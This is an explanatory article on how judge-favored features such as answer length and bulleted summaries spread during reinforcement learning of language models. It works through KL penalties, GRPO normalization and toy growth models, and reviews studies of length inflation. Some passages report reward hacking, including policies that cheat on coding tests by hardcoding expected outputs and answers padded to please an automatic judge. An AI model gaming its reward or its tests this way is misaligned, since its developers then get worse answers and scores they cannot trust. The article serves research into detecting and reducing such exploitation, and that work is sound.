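# How judge-favored features grow in language models during reinforcement learning

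## What a judge-favored feature is and how its growth is measured

A judge-favored feature is a measurable property of a language model's answers, such as their length or the presence of a bulleted list, that raises an automatic judge's score more than its effect on quality warrants. These features become more common during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A training run produces too many answers for people to grade them all, so another model usually does the grading, and any consistent bias in its grading pushes the trained model in the same direction at every step.

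### The training loop

In each training step, the policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt) writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. A judge scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that answers scoring above average become more probable and the others less so. The slightly changed model then receives the next batch. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs of thousands or even millions of such batches.

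The loop usually has a brake. Before the run, the developers set aside a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy. At each step they compare how probable an answer is under the policy with how probable it was under the frozen copy, and the further the two drift apart, the more they subtract from the score. In the form that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on the subject, writes out, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

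$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and r(x, y) is the judge's score. Researchers call this score the proxy reward because it stands in for a quality they want but cannot measure at scale. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The KL coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. A large β keeps the policy near where it began, while a small β lets it concentrate on the answers that the judge scores highest. The penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy would have written the text, not on the text's quality, so a habit the model already had, such as closing with a summary,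 can become more common while adding little to the penalty.

The first work on this kind of training for language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a target, and later practice settled on a small fixed value. Several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the divergence penalty. In training a model that works at a command line, Lambert's group found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Growth curves from runs with different values of β are therefore hard to compare directly.

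Three algorithms recur in the cases below. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training the first chat models, takes several update steps on each batch of answers. To limit the size of each update, it clips the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one to a narrow range around 1. It also trains a second model, the value function, to predict at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward the answer will receive.

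Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often 16 or more, then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An opening bulleted summary is therefore rewarded only when some answers in the group have one and others don't.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. DPO works backwards from that solution to adjust the policy directly, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many developers run DPO in rounds, which is called iterative preference optimization. In each round, the current policy writes answers, a judge ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking.

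### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge is a learned reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) describes the usual way to train one. Researchers collect pairs of answers with a label for the better one, then fit a model R so that the probability of answer 1 beating answer 2 equals exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Because the model learns from these labels without a definition of quality, it can treat anything that preferred answers tend to share as evidence that an answer is better. In the paper's three datasets, always picking the longer answer would have matched the label 56% to 63% of the time.

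A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. A rubric judge is also given a list of weighted criteria, written for the particular prompt, and checks them one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If the criteria are weighted 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and the last scores 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the answer earns its weight by avoiding the fault.

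The terms RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback) refer to the source of the preferences, so neither corresponds to just one of these kinds. A learned reward model can be trained on preferences from people or from an AI model. Of the three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, one has human labels, another uses upvote counts from a question-and-answer site, and the third has good and bad answers that were both written by a language model.

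Developers often knowingly train against a worse judge because it is cheaper. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against GPT-4o-mini and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, for occasional checks.

### One feature, from bonus to decoupling

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to someone asking how to get red wine out of a carpet. The first is four paragraphs long, and the second is the same four paragraphs with a bulleted summary on top. The judge gives the first 7.0 out of 10 and the second 7.5, but careful readers think the summary is worth about 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is the bonus, which is the extra score an answer gets for having the feature, with quality held fixed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as an equation in which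 a judge's score is true quality plus a bias term plus noise.

A feature can also spread without a bonus, because it makes answers better. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert compares answers from three open models before and after DPO. The earlier answers tend to be unbroken prose, while the later ones keep the facts but start with a definition and continue with headers and numbered lists. Lambert considers the later answers easier to read, with nothing lost. So the spread of lists alone does not show that anything has gone wrong.

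Prevalence is the share of the policy's answers that show the feature at a given step. If 12 of 300 sampled answers open with a bulleted summary at the start of training and 240 of 300 do at step 400, prevalence has risen from 4% to 80%. Onset is the step at which exploitation of the feature first passes a stated threshold, which researchers must choose.

Decoupling is the point after which more of the feature still raises the proxy reward but no longer raises reference quality, a separate and better measure not used in training. For example, a policy might first add summaries to long answers, where they help readers, and later add them to two-sentence answers, where they only repeat the text. The judge gives a higher score in both cases. Yang and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a policy opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so meets the criterion "well-organized"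 whatever the content. Onset and decoupling need not coincide, since a feature can start growing rapidly while it still improves answers.

Decoupling is easy to confuse with overfitting, but the remedy for one does nothing for the other. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, so testing it on new prompts reveals the problem. Lambert points out that an over-optimized policy does earn higher scores from the judge, on new prompts as well as old. Detecting decoupling therefore requires a different measure.

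### Following a feature through training

To plot a feature's trajectory, researchers save copies of the policy (checkpoints) at regular intervals during training, give each copy the same prompts, and measure the answers. The prompts stay fixed because some questions invite lists and others don't, so a change in the mix would look like a change in the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts in each of two domains, every 25 training iterations. A sample of that size is usable but imprecise, since with one answer to each of 300 prompts, a feature whose true prevalence is 50% can show up in anywhere from about 44% to 56% of answers by chance.

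Researchers need a counter or a classifier to measure the feature itself. Length is a count of tokens, but most other features require a judgment about what to include. When Wang and colleagues tracked a preference for answers in three parts, their pattern matcher counted answers whose overall structure had three parts but left out plain lists of three items, since many tasks naturally produce those. Five of the researchers also read 120 answers from four of their runs, without seeing the training step or the reward, and labeled the feature in question absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and their labels differed by only one level on 34 of the other 35. So people can tell a model with a habit from one without it, but they are less consistent at the borders between levels, which is where a feature's onset lies.

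Reference quality is harder to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and required all three to agree on each criterion. Yang and colleagues used a single judge, stronger than the training judge, every 20 steps on test questions separate from the training prompts. In their main medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

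The 41-point gap between those figures is weak evidence on its own, because the stronger judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues rely instead on the divergence, because a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. The argument is sound unless, as they concede, the stronger judge's errors change as the answers change. This is a risk late in training, when a policy may well write answers unlike any that people have checked the judge on. They therefore also looked at the answers themselves and found the late ones full of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

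A reference judge can also miss the same flaws as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the model from before training. Even a clear divergence between two curves shows only that the reward as a whole no longer tracks quality. To attribute the divergence to one feature, researchers also need that feature's own curve, and ideally a run where they set the feature's bonus themselves.

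### How a curve can mislead

Much of the older evidence measures a feature only before and after training. Singhal and colleagues compared Llama-7B models, small by present standards, before and after PPO. On one set of questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then sorted answers into length buckets 20 tokens wide and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores within a bucket; the rest came from moving to longer buckets. This is strong evidence about what the policy learned, but it doesn't show whether length rose gradually throughout the run, jumped in the first fifty steps, or overshot and then partly fell back.

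Reversals are the most serious changes to miss. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical prompts against a weak judge. The policy's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of health questions, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Someone comparing only the first and last models would still have seen a large improvement, and would not have known that the model from step 200 was better.

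Curves with many points can also mislead. Smoothing makes change look steadier than it was. Yang and colleagues plot one comparison as three-point rolling means of scores taken 20 steps apart. On such a plot, a jump that took a single step appears as a 60-step climb that starts before the jump. Averaging runs that jump at different steps also produces a gradual rise, even though no single run rose gradually. Widely spaced checkpoints, by contrast, can make slow growth look sudden.

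Applying a threshold to a feature's growth curve gives a single step for its onset. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models that learn to cheat on coding tests, defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat, so a run that levels off at 45% never has an onset. Wang and colleagues averaged each of their runs over five steps, then tried 12 combinations of thresholds. Every combination put the onset of a favored word or phrase in health answers between steps 91 and 95, but the onset of the three-part format ranged from step 301 to step 443. The width of the range is more informative than a single onset step, because a narrow range means an abrupt change and a wide one means a gradual change. Wang and colleagues' prevalence figure covers only answers with near-perfect scores. Answers that collect a bonus are more likely to be in that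 group, so the figure will tend to be higher than the share among all answers.

Luck also affects how a feature grows. Runs with identical settings still differ in their random seed, which affects, among other things, which answers the policy samples, and a rare feature can earn its bonus only once it has appeared. The best evidence on repeated runs comes from coding. In *hacktrace* (2026), ten runs of one setting ended in three different ways. Seven produced programs that passed at least 90% of the visible tests but under 2% of the full set, two collapsed and passed nothing, and one produced honest programs that solved almost nothing. Deng and colleagues ran eight training recipes ten times each and tested how well five runs of a recipe predicted the median onset in the other five. The typical error was about 24%.

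Most published trajectories of judge-favored features come from a single run. Yang and colleagues say this is true of nearly all of theirs. The one setting they ran twice tested their remedy, which hides a random part of the rubric at each step. In the first run, it raised a mid-sized model's reference score on the medical questions from 23.2 to 26.2, but the second run scored only 23.1.

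## How a rewarded feature spreads through a policy

Few repeated runs are available to compare, so a toy model can help illustrate how a feature would grow under the simplest assumptions. In this model, an answer either opens with a bulleted summary or doesn't. A share p of the answers has the summary, the judge adds a bonus b for it, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The final value of p depends on the KL penalty, and how p changes along the way depends on how the optimizer turns scores into updates.

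### Where growth stops

The best policy under the KL penalty is the rescaled solution that DPO works backwards from, in which each answer carries a factor of exp(r/β). An answer with the summary earns b more than one without it, so it gains an extra factor of exp(b/β). The rescaling affects both kinds of answer equally and drops out of the odds, the ratio of answers with the feature to answers without it:

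$$\frac{p_{\text{end}}}{1-p_{\text{end}}} \;=\; \frac{p_{\text{start}}}{1-p_{\text{start}}} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's answers have the summary (odds of 1 to 19), that b is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that β is 0.05. Then b/β is 4, the odds grow about 55-fold, and about 74% of answers end up with the summary. Halving the bonus would reduce that to 28%, while halving β instead would raise it above 99%. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives the same factor for DPO. If annotators share a bias c toward some attribute and the policy absorbs it, the odds of a response with the attribute over an otherwise identical one without it grow by a factor of exp(c/β).

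A fixed penalty sets a ceiling on how common the feature becomes, but the ceiling can be very close to 100%. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* for competing ways of solving a problem. Once the reward gap between the best and second-best ways, divided by β, passes a finite threshold, the penalized optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best. When β is zero, as in several recent recipes, the toy model has no ceiling below 100%. In iterative preference optimization, the factor applies again every round if the developer uses each round's policy as the next reference policy.

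The formula needs a correction when answers with and without the summary differ in more than the bonus. What matters then, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is the average of exp(r/β) among each kind of answer, and the odds grow by the ratio of the two averages. An exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. A feature can therefore spread because its scores vary more, even if it earns no bonus on average. Say that both kinds of answer have the same mean score and that scores follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for answers with the summary and 0.10 for the rest. At β = 0.05 the odds grow about 12-fold, and prevalence goes from 5% to 39%. (With a large β, comparing the ordinary averages is enough.)

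### Why a steady bonus can look like a jump

The endpoint formula contains no time, so the path needs a second equation. Give the policy a single adjustable number z, the log-odds of writing a summary, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average bonus per answer is then bp. Plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of that average, which is bp(1 − p). A small change in z in turn changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η and no KL penalty, the two steps together give

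$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;=\; \eta\, b\; p^2 (1-p)^2$$

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, for different reasons. The first is that training can favor summaries only by comparing answers that have them with answers that don't, and when summaries are rare, there are few answers with them to compare. The second is that the effect of a given increase in log-odds on prevalence depends on how common the feature already is. Raising the log-odds, z, by 1 takes a feature from 1% to 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%.

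In units of 1/(ηb), a feature takes about 108 units of time to go from 1% to 50% prevalence, and about 95 of those pass before it reaches 10%. A feature that starts at 10% needs only 13 units to reach 50%, and another 13 take it to 90%. On a plot of the run from 1% to 90%, the curve would stay below 10% for more than three-quarters of the time and then rise steeply, even though neither the judge nor the learning rate had changed. A feature that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,013 units to reach 50%, almost ten times as long as one that starts at 1%. Doubling the bonus would halve either time.

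A KL penalty changes this path by replacing b with b − β(z − z_start). The push weakens as the log-odds move away from their starting value, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the example that ends at 74%, the push has fallen to about a quarter of its original strength when half the answers have a summary.

Several published derivations support the growth equation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives the same squared factor for a policy that can give a good or a bad answer, with the gap in average advantage (an answer's score relative to the others) in place of b. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) finds that an answer's own contribution to its growth in log-odds is proportional to its current probability, and concludes that wrongly rewarding a very unlikely answer has a negligible effect. That guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and in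 a longer run the answer must be rarer for it to hold. The toy model shows the same pattern, with a feature at 0.1% barely moving for hundreds of time units and then taking over.

A different update rule gives a less dramatic curve. Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution of answers changes, instead of how much the parameters change. It leads to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;=\; \eta\, b\; p(1-p)$$

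This is the logistic curve, which biologists know as the simplest case of the replicator equation for competing types in a population. Log-odds now rise at a constant rate. The climb from 1% to 50% spends about 52% of its time below 10%, compared with 88% under plain policy gradient. (The totals themselves aren't comparable, because a learning rate means something different under each rule.)

Papers on language models often use the replicator form because it is easier to solve. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses it but calls it an idealized simplification of policy-gradient updates. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent nearly reproduces the replicator equation and that natural gradient reproduces it exactly. Most developers use Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient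 by a running estimate of its typical size. In a model with one parameter, that would cancel much of the slow start. Both equations produce an S-shaped curve under constant pressure, though they differ in how long the slow start lasts. A sudden rise alone is therefore no evidence that something in the run changed.

### How GRPO rescales the bonus

So far, a bonus of 0.2 has pushed twice as hard as a bonus of 0.1. This need not be true under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a group has eight equally good answers and only one has the summary, which earns it a bonus of b. The mean score is then b/8 above the score of the other seven, and the answer with the summary is 7b/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is b√7/8, so dividing gives √7, or about 2.65, regardless of the size of b.

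The division enlarges smaller bonuses by a larger factor. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, with scores of 0 and 1 in a group of eight, omitting the division would shrink the advantage by nearly a factor of 3. For a bonus of 0.2, the factor is about 15.

The cancellation depends on the answers being equally good, which they seldom are. If quality scores within the group have a standard deviation of s, and the answer with the summary is of average quality, its advantage is

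$$A \;=\; \frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,b}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tfrac{7}{64}\,b^2}}$$

| Spread of quality in the group (s) | Advantage when b = 0.02 | Advantage when b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.17 |

When the answers vary a lot in quality, a bonus ten times larger has about ten times the effect, but when they hardly vary, even a tiny bonus can have as much effect as a large one. The effect of a bonus could therefore grow partway through a run even if the bonus stays the same. For example, if a policy learns to satisfy the same rubric criteria in all eight answers, the judge's slight preference for bullets may be the only remaining source of difference in their scores.

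Yu Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the cancellation in a setting without a judge. Wang trained models to do household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would see next. Most of the reward came from completing the task, so when every attempt in a group failed, the extra reward supplied most of the differences in score. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, the normalized advantages reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend across the tenfold range. (They exceed 2.65 because each group pooled up to 200 individual steps.) In all three runs, the model ended up succeeding at 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of runs without the extra reward. A penalty for invalid actions also varied within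 these groups, but the runs with only the penalty didn't collapse.

Scores from learned reward models are noisy as well as biased. When a group's answers differ little in quality, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards magnifies both the noise and small biases. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and variety when a learned model supplied the reward.

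The division also changes the shape of the growth curve. Rad and colleagues replace the squared factor with [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) for a noiseless yes/no reward and large groups. A feature climbing from 1% to 50% then spends about 73% of that time below 10%, a share between those for the plain and natural gradients. The start is even slower in small groups, because a group of eight almost never contains a rare feature more than once, and most groups don't contain it at all.

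Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when all its scores are equal, because it contributes nothing to the update. For a yes/no reward, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that an answer is rewarded and G is the group size. When a feature appears in 0.1% of summaries, more than 99% of groups of eight are silent about it. A batch of 128 groups contains one summary with the feature on average, and over a third of batches contain none. When growth begins therefore depends heavily on chance, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in a small population. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare feature, and Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt could make cheating on coding tests start earlier.

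### When more of the feature stops helping

Length illustrates decoupling better than a yes/no feature does, because extra words can help at first and hurt later. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose quality changes at a rate of 4 − L per additional hundred words. Total quality is then 4L − L²/2, which rises more and more slowly to a peak of 8 at L = 4, or 400 words, and then falls.

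Now suppose the judge adds a bonus of 3 per hundred words. The judge's score rises as long as (4 − L) + 3 is positive, so growth stops at L = 7, where quality is only 3.5. If the policy starts at L = 1, its initial quality is also 3.5. Over the run, quality more than doubles and then loses the entire gain, while the judge's score rises throughout, from 6.5 to 24.5.

Decoupling occurs at L = 4, but the length curve shows no distinct change there. Suppose that length grows in proportion to the slope of the judge's score, as it would under simple gradient ascent on the average length. Growth is then fastest at the start, when extra words help most, and has slowed to half that speed by the time they stop helping. Three-quarters of the total gain in the judge's score comes before decoupling. How fast a feature is growing, or whether its growth is slowing, therefore doesn't show whether the growth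 is harmful.

Reward hacking would also start at L = 4 under Wang and colleagues' definition, although the bonus has favored longer answers since the first step.

The loss from peak quality is half the square of the bonus, so halving the bonus removes three-quarters of the loss. With a bonus of 1 instead of 3, growth would stop at L = 5 and quality would fall only from 8 to 7.5. A KL penalty could also stop growth earlier, even at exactly L = 4, but to choose the right strength a developer would need to know the size of the bonus and how fast quality changes with length.

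### What a single feature leaves out

The average bonus can mislead when a judge's bonus differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose that summaries earn +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, and that the policy can tell the two halves apart. If summaries start at 5% prevalence and β = 0.05, their prevalence rises to 74% on the first half and falls to 0.1% on the second. Overall prevalence rises to 37% even though the average bonus is zero, because a feature that starts out rare has much more room to rise than to fall. Shapira and colleagues make a related point about agreement with a user's false beliefs. The change tends to be small on prompts where the model almost always or almost never agrees, so most of the shift comes from prompts where it sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

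Reinforcement learning can also spread a feature that earns no reward itself but tends to appear in rewarded answers. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with a small model, Gemma 3 1B, which they first trained to give its name as Alice in about half its answers and as Bob in the rest. As Alice, the model answered questions with one label correctly and refused those with another, and as Bob it did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with the first label only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Averaged over five runs, the share of answers given as Alice rose to nearly 100%. A turn of phrase could spread in the same way if the policy tends to use it in answers that score well for other reasons.

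When two features earn the same reward, the more common one can crowd out the other. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain gradient ascent, the ratio between two equally and maximally rewarded options keeps growing in favor of the one that started ahead. Suppose that 10% of answers open with a bulleted summary, 5% open with a one-line verdict in bold, and the rest have neither, and that the judge favors both openings equally. By the time answers with neither have fallen to 4%, their equations give 88% summaries and 8% verdicts. The ratio has grown from two to one to eleven to one, whereas under the replicator equation it would have stayed the same. Which feature a policy ends up with may therefore depend more on how common each was before training than on how the judge ranks them.

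Training cannot adjust each feature of a language model's answers independently. In the equation that Shang and colleagues derive for an answer's log-odds, the second part adds up contributions from every other answer according to how similar their internal representations are. If the judge rewards answers with bulleted lists, bulleted summaries can therefore become more common before the policy has written many of them. This could shorten the long wait that the toy model predicts for rare features.

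Huang and colleagues measured this kind of coupling in Qwen2.5-7B's correct solutions to math problems by comparing the parameter changes that would make each solution more likely. Reinforcing one solution tended to reinforce others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used different methods. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simpler than real training, since it covers one prompt at a time and assumes exact gradients.

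In 325 GRPO coding runs by Deng and colleagues, the starting rate of cheating did not determine when cheating took over, and some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The order of the training prompts and the learning rate also affected when cheating took over. In one of the two environments, sloppy solutions that passed only the example tests were fairly common from the start and hardcoding of the expected outputs was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate.

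To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that keeps the toy model's log-odds but gives each prompt its own values. It also adds terms for how reinforcing a behavior on one prompt changes that behavior on the others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model with a typical error of 11%. Running each recipe five times gave more than twice that error.

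## Response length in training against a learned reward model

Length is the judge-favored feature that researchers have studied longest. By 2023 several teams had noticed that PPO made answers longer, and most had dismissed this as an artifact of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues traced it to the reward model instead. Later work showed that the algorithm can lengthen answers too, so an increase in length during training is not by itself evidence that the judge is biased.

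### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal and colleagues used three datasets: WebGPT (open-ended questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations in which a language model wrote the answers). Each had its own reward model, and PPO generally ran for 150 to 200 steps. Average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The researchers cut off each test answer at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have hit the limit, and Stack answers could have grown more without it.

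In a comparison within length buckets, only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT did not depend on longer answers. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers had little room to get longer.

The estimate is unreliable when few buckets contain answers from both before and after training, as on WebGPT and Stack. The researchers repeated it on runs with three times the KL coefficient, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. In these runs, the fixed-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. Longer answers account for most of the gain on WebGPT, though the exact share is uncertain.

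They then removed the reward model altogether and scored answers by length alone:

$$R^*(y) \;=\; 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length L. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5. A panel of prompted OpenAI models, used in place of human annotators, preferred the answers of the policy trained on this reward to the starting model's 56% of the time. For the policy trained against the real reward model, the figure was 58%. On Stack, the figures were 59% with the length-only reward and 58% with the real one, and on RLCD they were 64% and 63%.

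The simulated annotators may favor long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't fully explain the length-only policy's results. When they sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on length without a KL penalty produced answers that averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. The researchers hypothesize that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely have written, so the policy reaches the target length by adding description. If so, some of the added length did improve the answers.

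### Why the reward model was to blame

Singhal and colleagues first tried to stop the growth in length by changing PPO. They raised the KL coefficient, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, and swapped overlong answers out of each batch. On WebGPT, the changes that worked held answers to between 120 and 128 tokens. But in every successful run, answers were still longer than before training, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO. The length penalty and swapping out long answers each prevented the reward from rising at all on two of the three datasets.

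Changing the reward model had a larger effect. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the standard reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. The researchers balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, the reward model trained on the balanced data had a correlation of −0.09. PPO against this reward model shortened the answers from 203 tokens to 148, and simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. Since the training algorithm was the same, this is strong evidence that the original reward model caused the growth on Stack.

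Balancing didn't work on every dataset. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but the reward model was then right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

The RLCD result is odd, because a reward model shouldn't learn to favor length from data in which longer answers win only half the time. To see how it might, Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs. Where a model was confident, it had usually favored the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The models apparently learned little from most of the data and learned to favor length from a small, easy part of it.

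A reward model for harmlessness is a useful control. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and harmless. PPO against it didn't lengthen the answers.

### Growth over the course of a run

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that response length kept rising throughout PPO training with an ordinary reward model. On a summarization task, removing the KL penalty made the final summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

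Their results also show that the correlation between score and length poorly predicts how much a policy's answers will lengthen. Across three reward models, the correlation ranged from about 0.18 to 0.39. The policy trained against the model with the weakest correlation lengthened its answers by 34%, while the one trained against the model with the strongest lengthened them by 2%. One possible reason is that these correlations pool answers to different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and may also tend to score well, but the policy has no control over which prompts it gets. The judge's preference among answers to the same prompt, which Singhal and colleagues measured, pushes the policy toward longer answers.

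Answers can still grow longer in training against more recent reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO for 400 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025. Length rose throughout training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, the larger model's answers grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The researchers also trained both models with their own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR³), which discounts the reward of longer answers.

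| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B with GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

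An AI judge scores both benchmarks, but only the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The smaller model with GRPO gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, so training made it worse by the corrected measure. The larger model improved on both, so its extra length came alongside a real gain.

### Rescaling the reward

GR³ begins with a reward between 0 and 1. The reward model scores the policy's answer and a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, and a sigmoid function converts the difference into R. A difference of 0 gives R = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and large differences give values just below 1. The method then multiplies R by a discount that depends on the answer's length ℓ relative to the average length in its group:

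$$\hat{R} \;=\; R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

GRPO then computes advantages from these reduced rewards as usual. In the chat runs, α was 0.00133, so an answer of average length lost 0.13% of its reward and one twice as long lost 0.27%.

A discount this small can matter because the sigmoid shrinks the differences between high scores. Suppose a group contains an answer of average length and one twice as long, and the reward model scores the longer answer one point higher. Early in training, the short answer might score the same as the reference answer and the long one a point above it. Their rewards are then 0.50 and 0.73, and the discount barely changes them. Late in training, they might score 7 and 8 points above the reference. Their rewards would be 0.9991 and 0.9997 without the discount, but with it they are 0.9978 and 0.9970, so the short answer gets the higher reward.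 If the other answers in the group score about as well, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns this small difference into a large advantage.

This fits the length curve Li and colleagues observed, which rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to multiplying the reward by the discount, which reduces a higher reward by more. But that effect can at most double as R rises from 0.5 to 1, so the flattening of the sigmoid probably contributed more.

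Multiplying also avoids a problem with subtracting a fixed amount per token, which is that a policy can raise its reward by writing less even if the answer gets worse. Li and colleagues tried subtracting penalties of several sizes, and each made length fall rapidly and performance suffer badly. They also tried penalizing only answers above a threshold reward. In the chat setting, this led to shorter answers than the starting model's and a lower reward than standard GRPO.

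They chose α in a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value at which an answer of average length with the group's best reward would almost never have a negative advantage. In math, where an answer is either right or wrong, they could use 0.33, about 250 times the value for chat.

For the larger model, the doubling in length was almost entirely unnecessary. With GR³, its Arena-Hard answers were seven tokens longer after training than before, and its score was at least as good as with GRPO. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so any bias toward long answers in its judge would have favored the GRPO model. The smaller model kept about a fifth of extra length, which may or may not have been useful. Both models may also have needed the temporary growth to find better answers, since the variants that cut length more aggressively did worse.

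Singhal and colleagues' attempts to limit length during PPO had always lowered reward. One likely reason for the difference is that their reward models had learned little besides length, whereas the policy could raise its Skywork-Reward-V2 score in other ways.

### Growth caused by the optimizer

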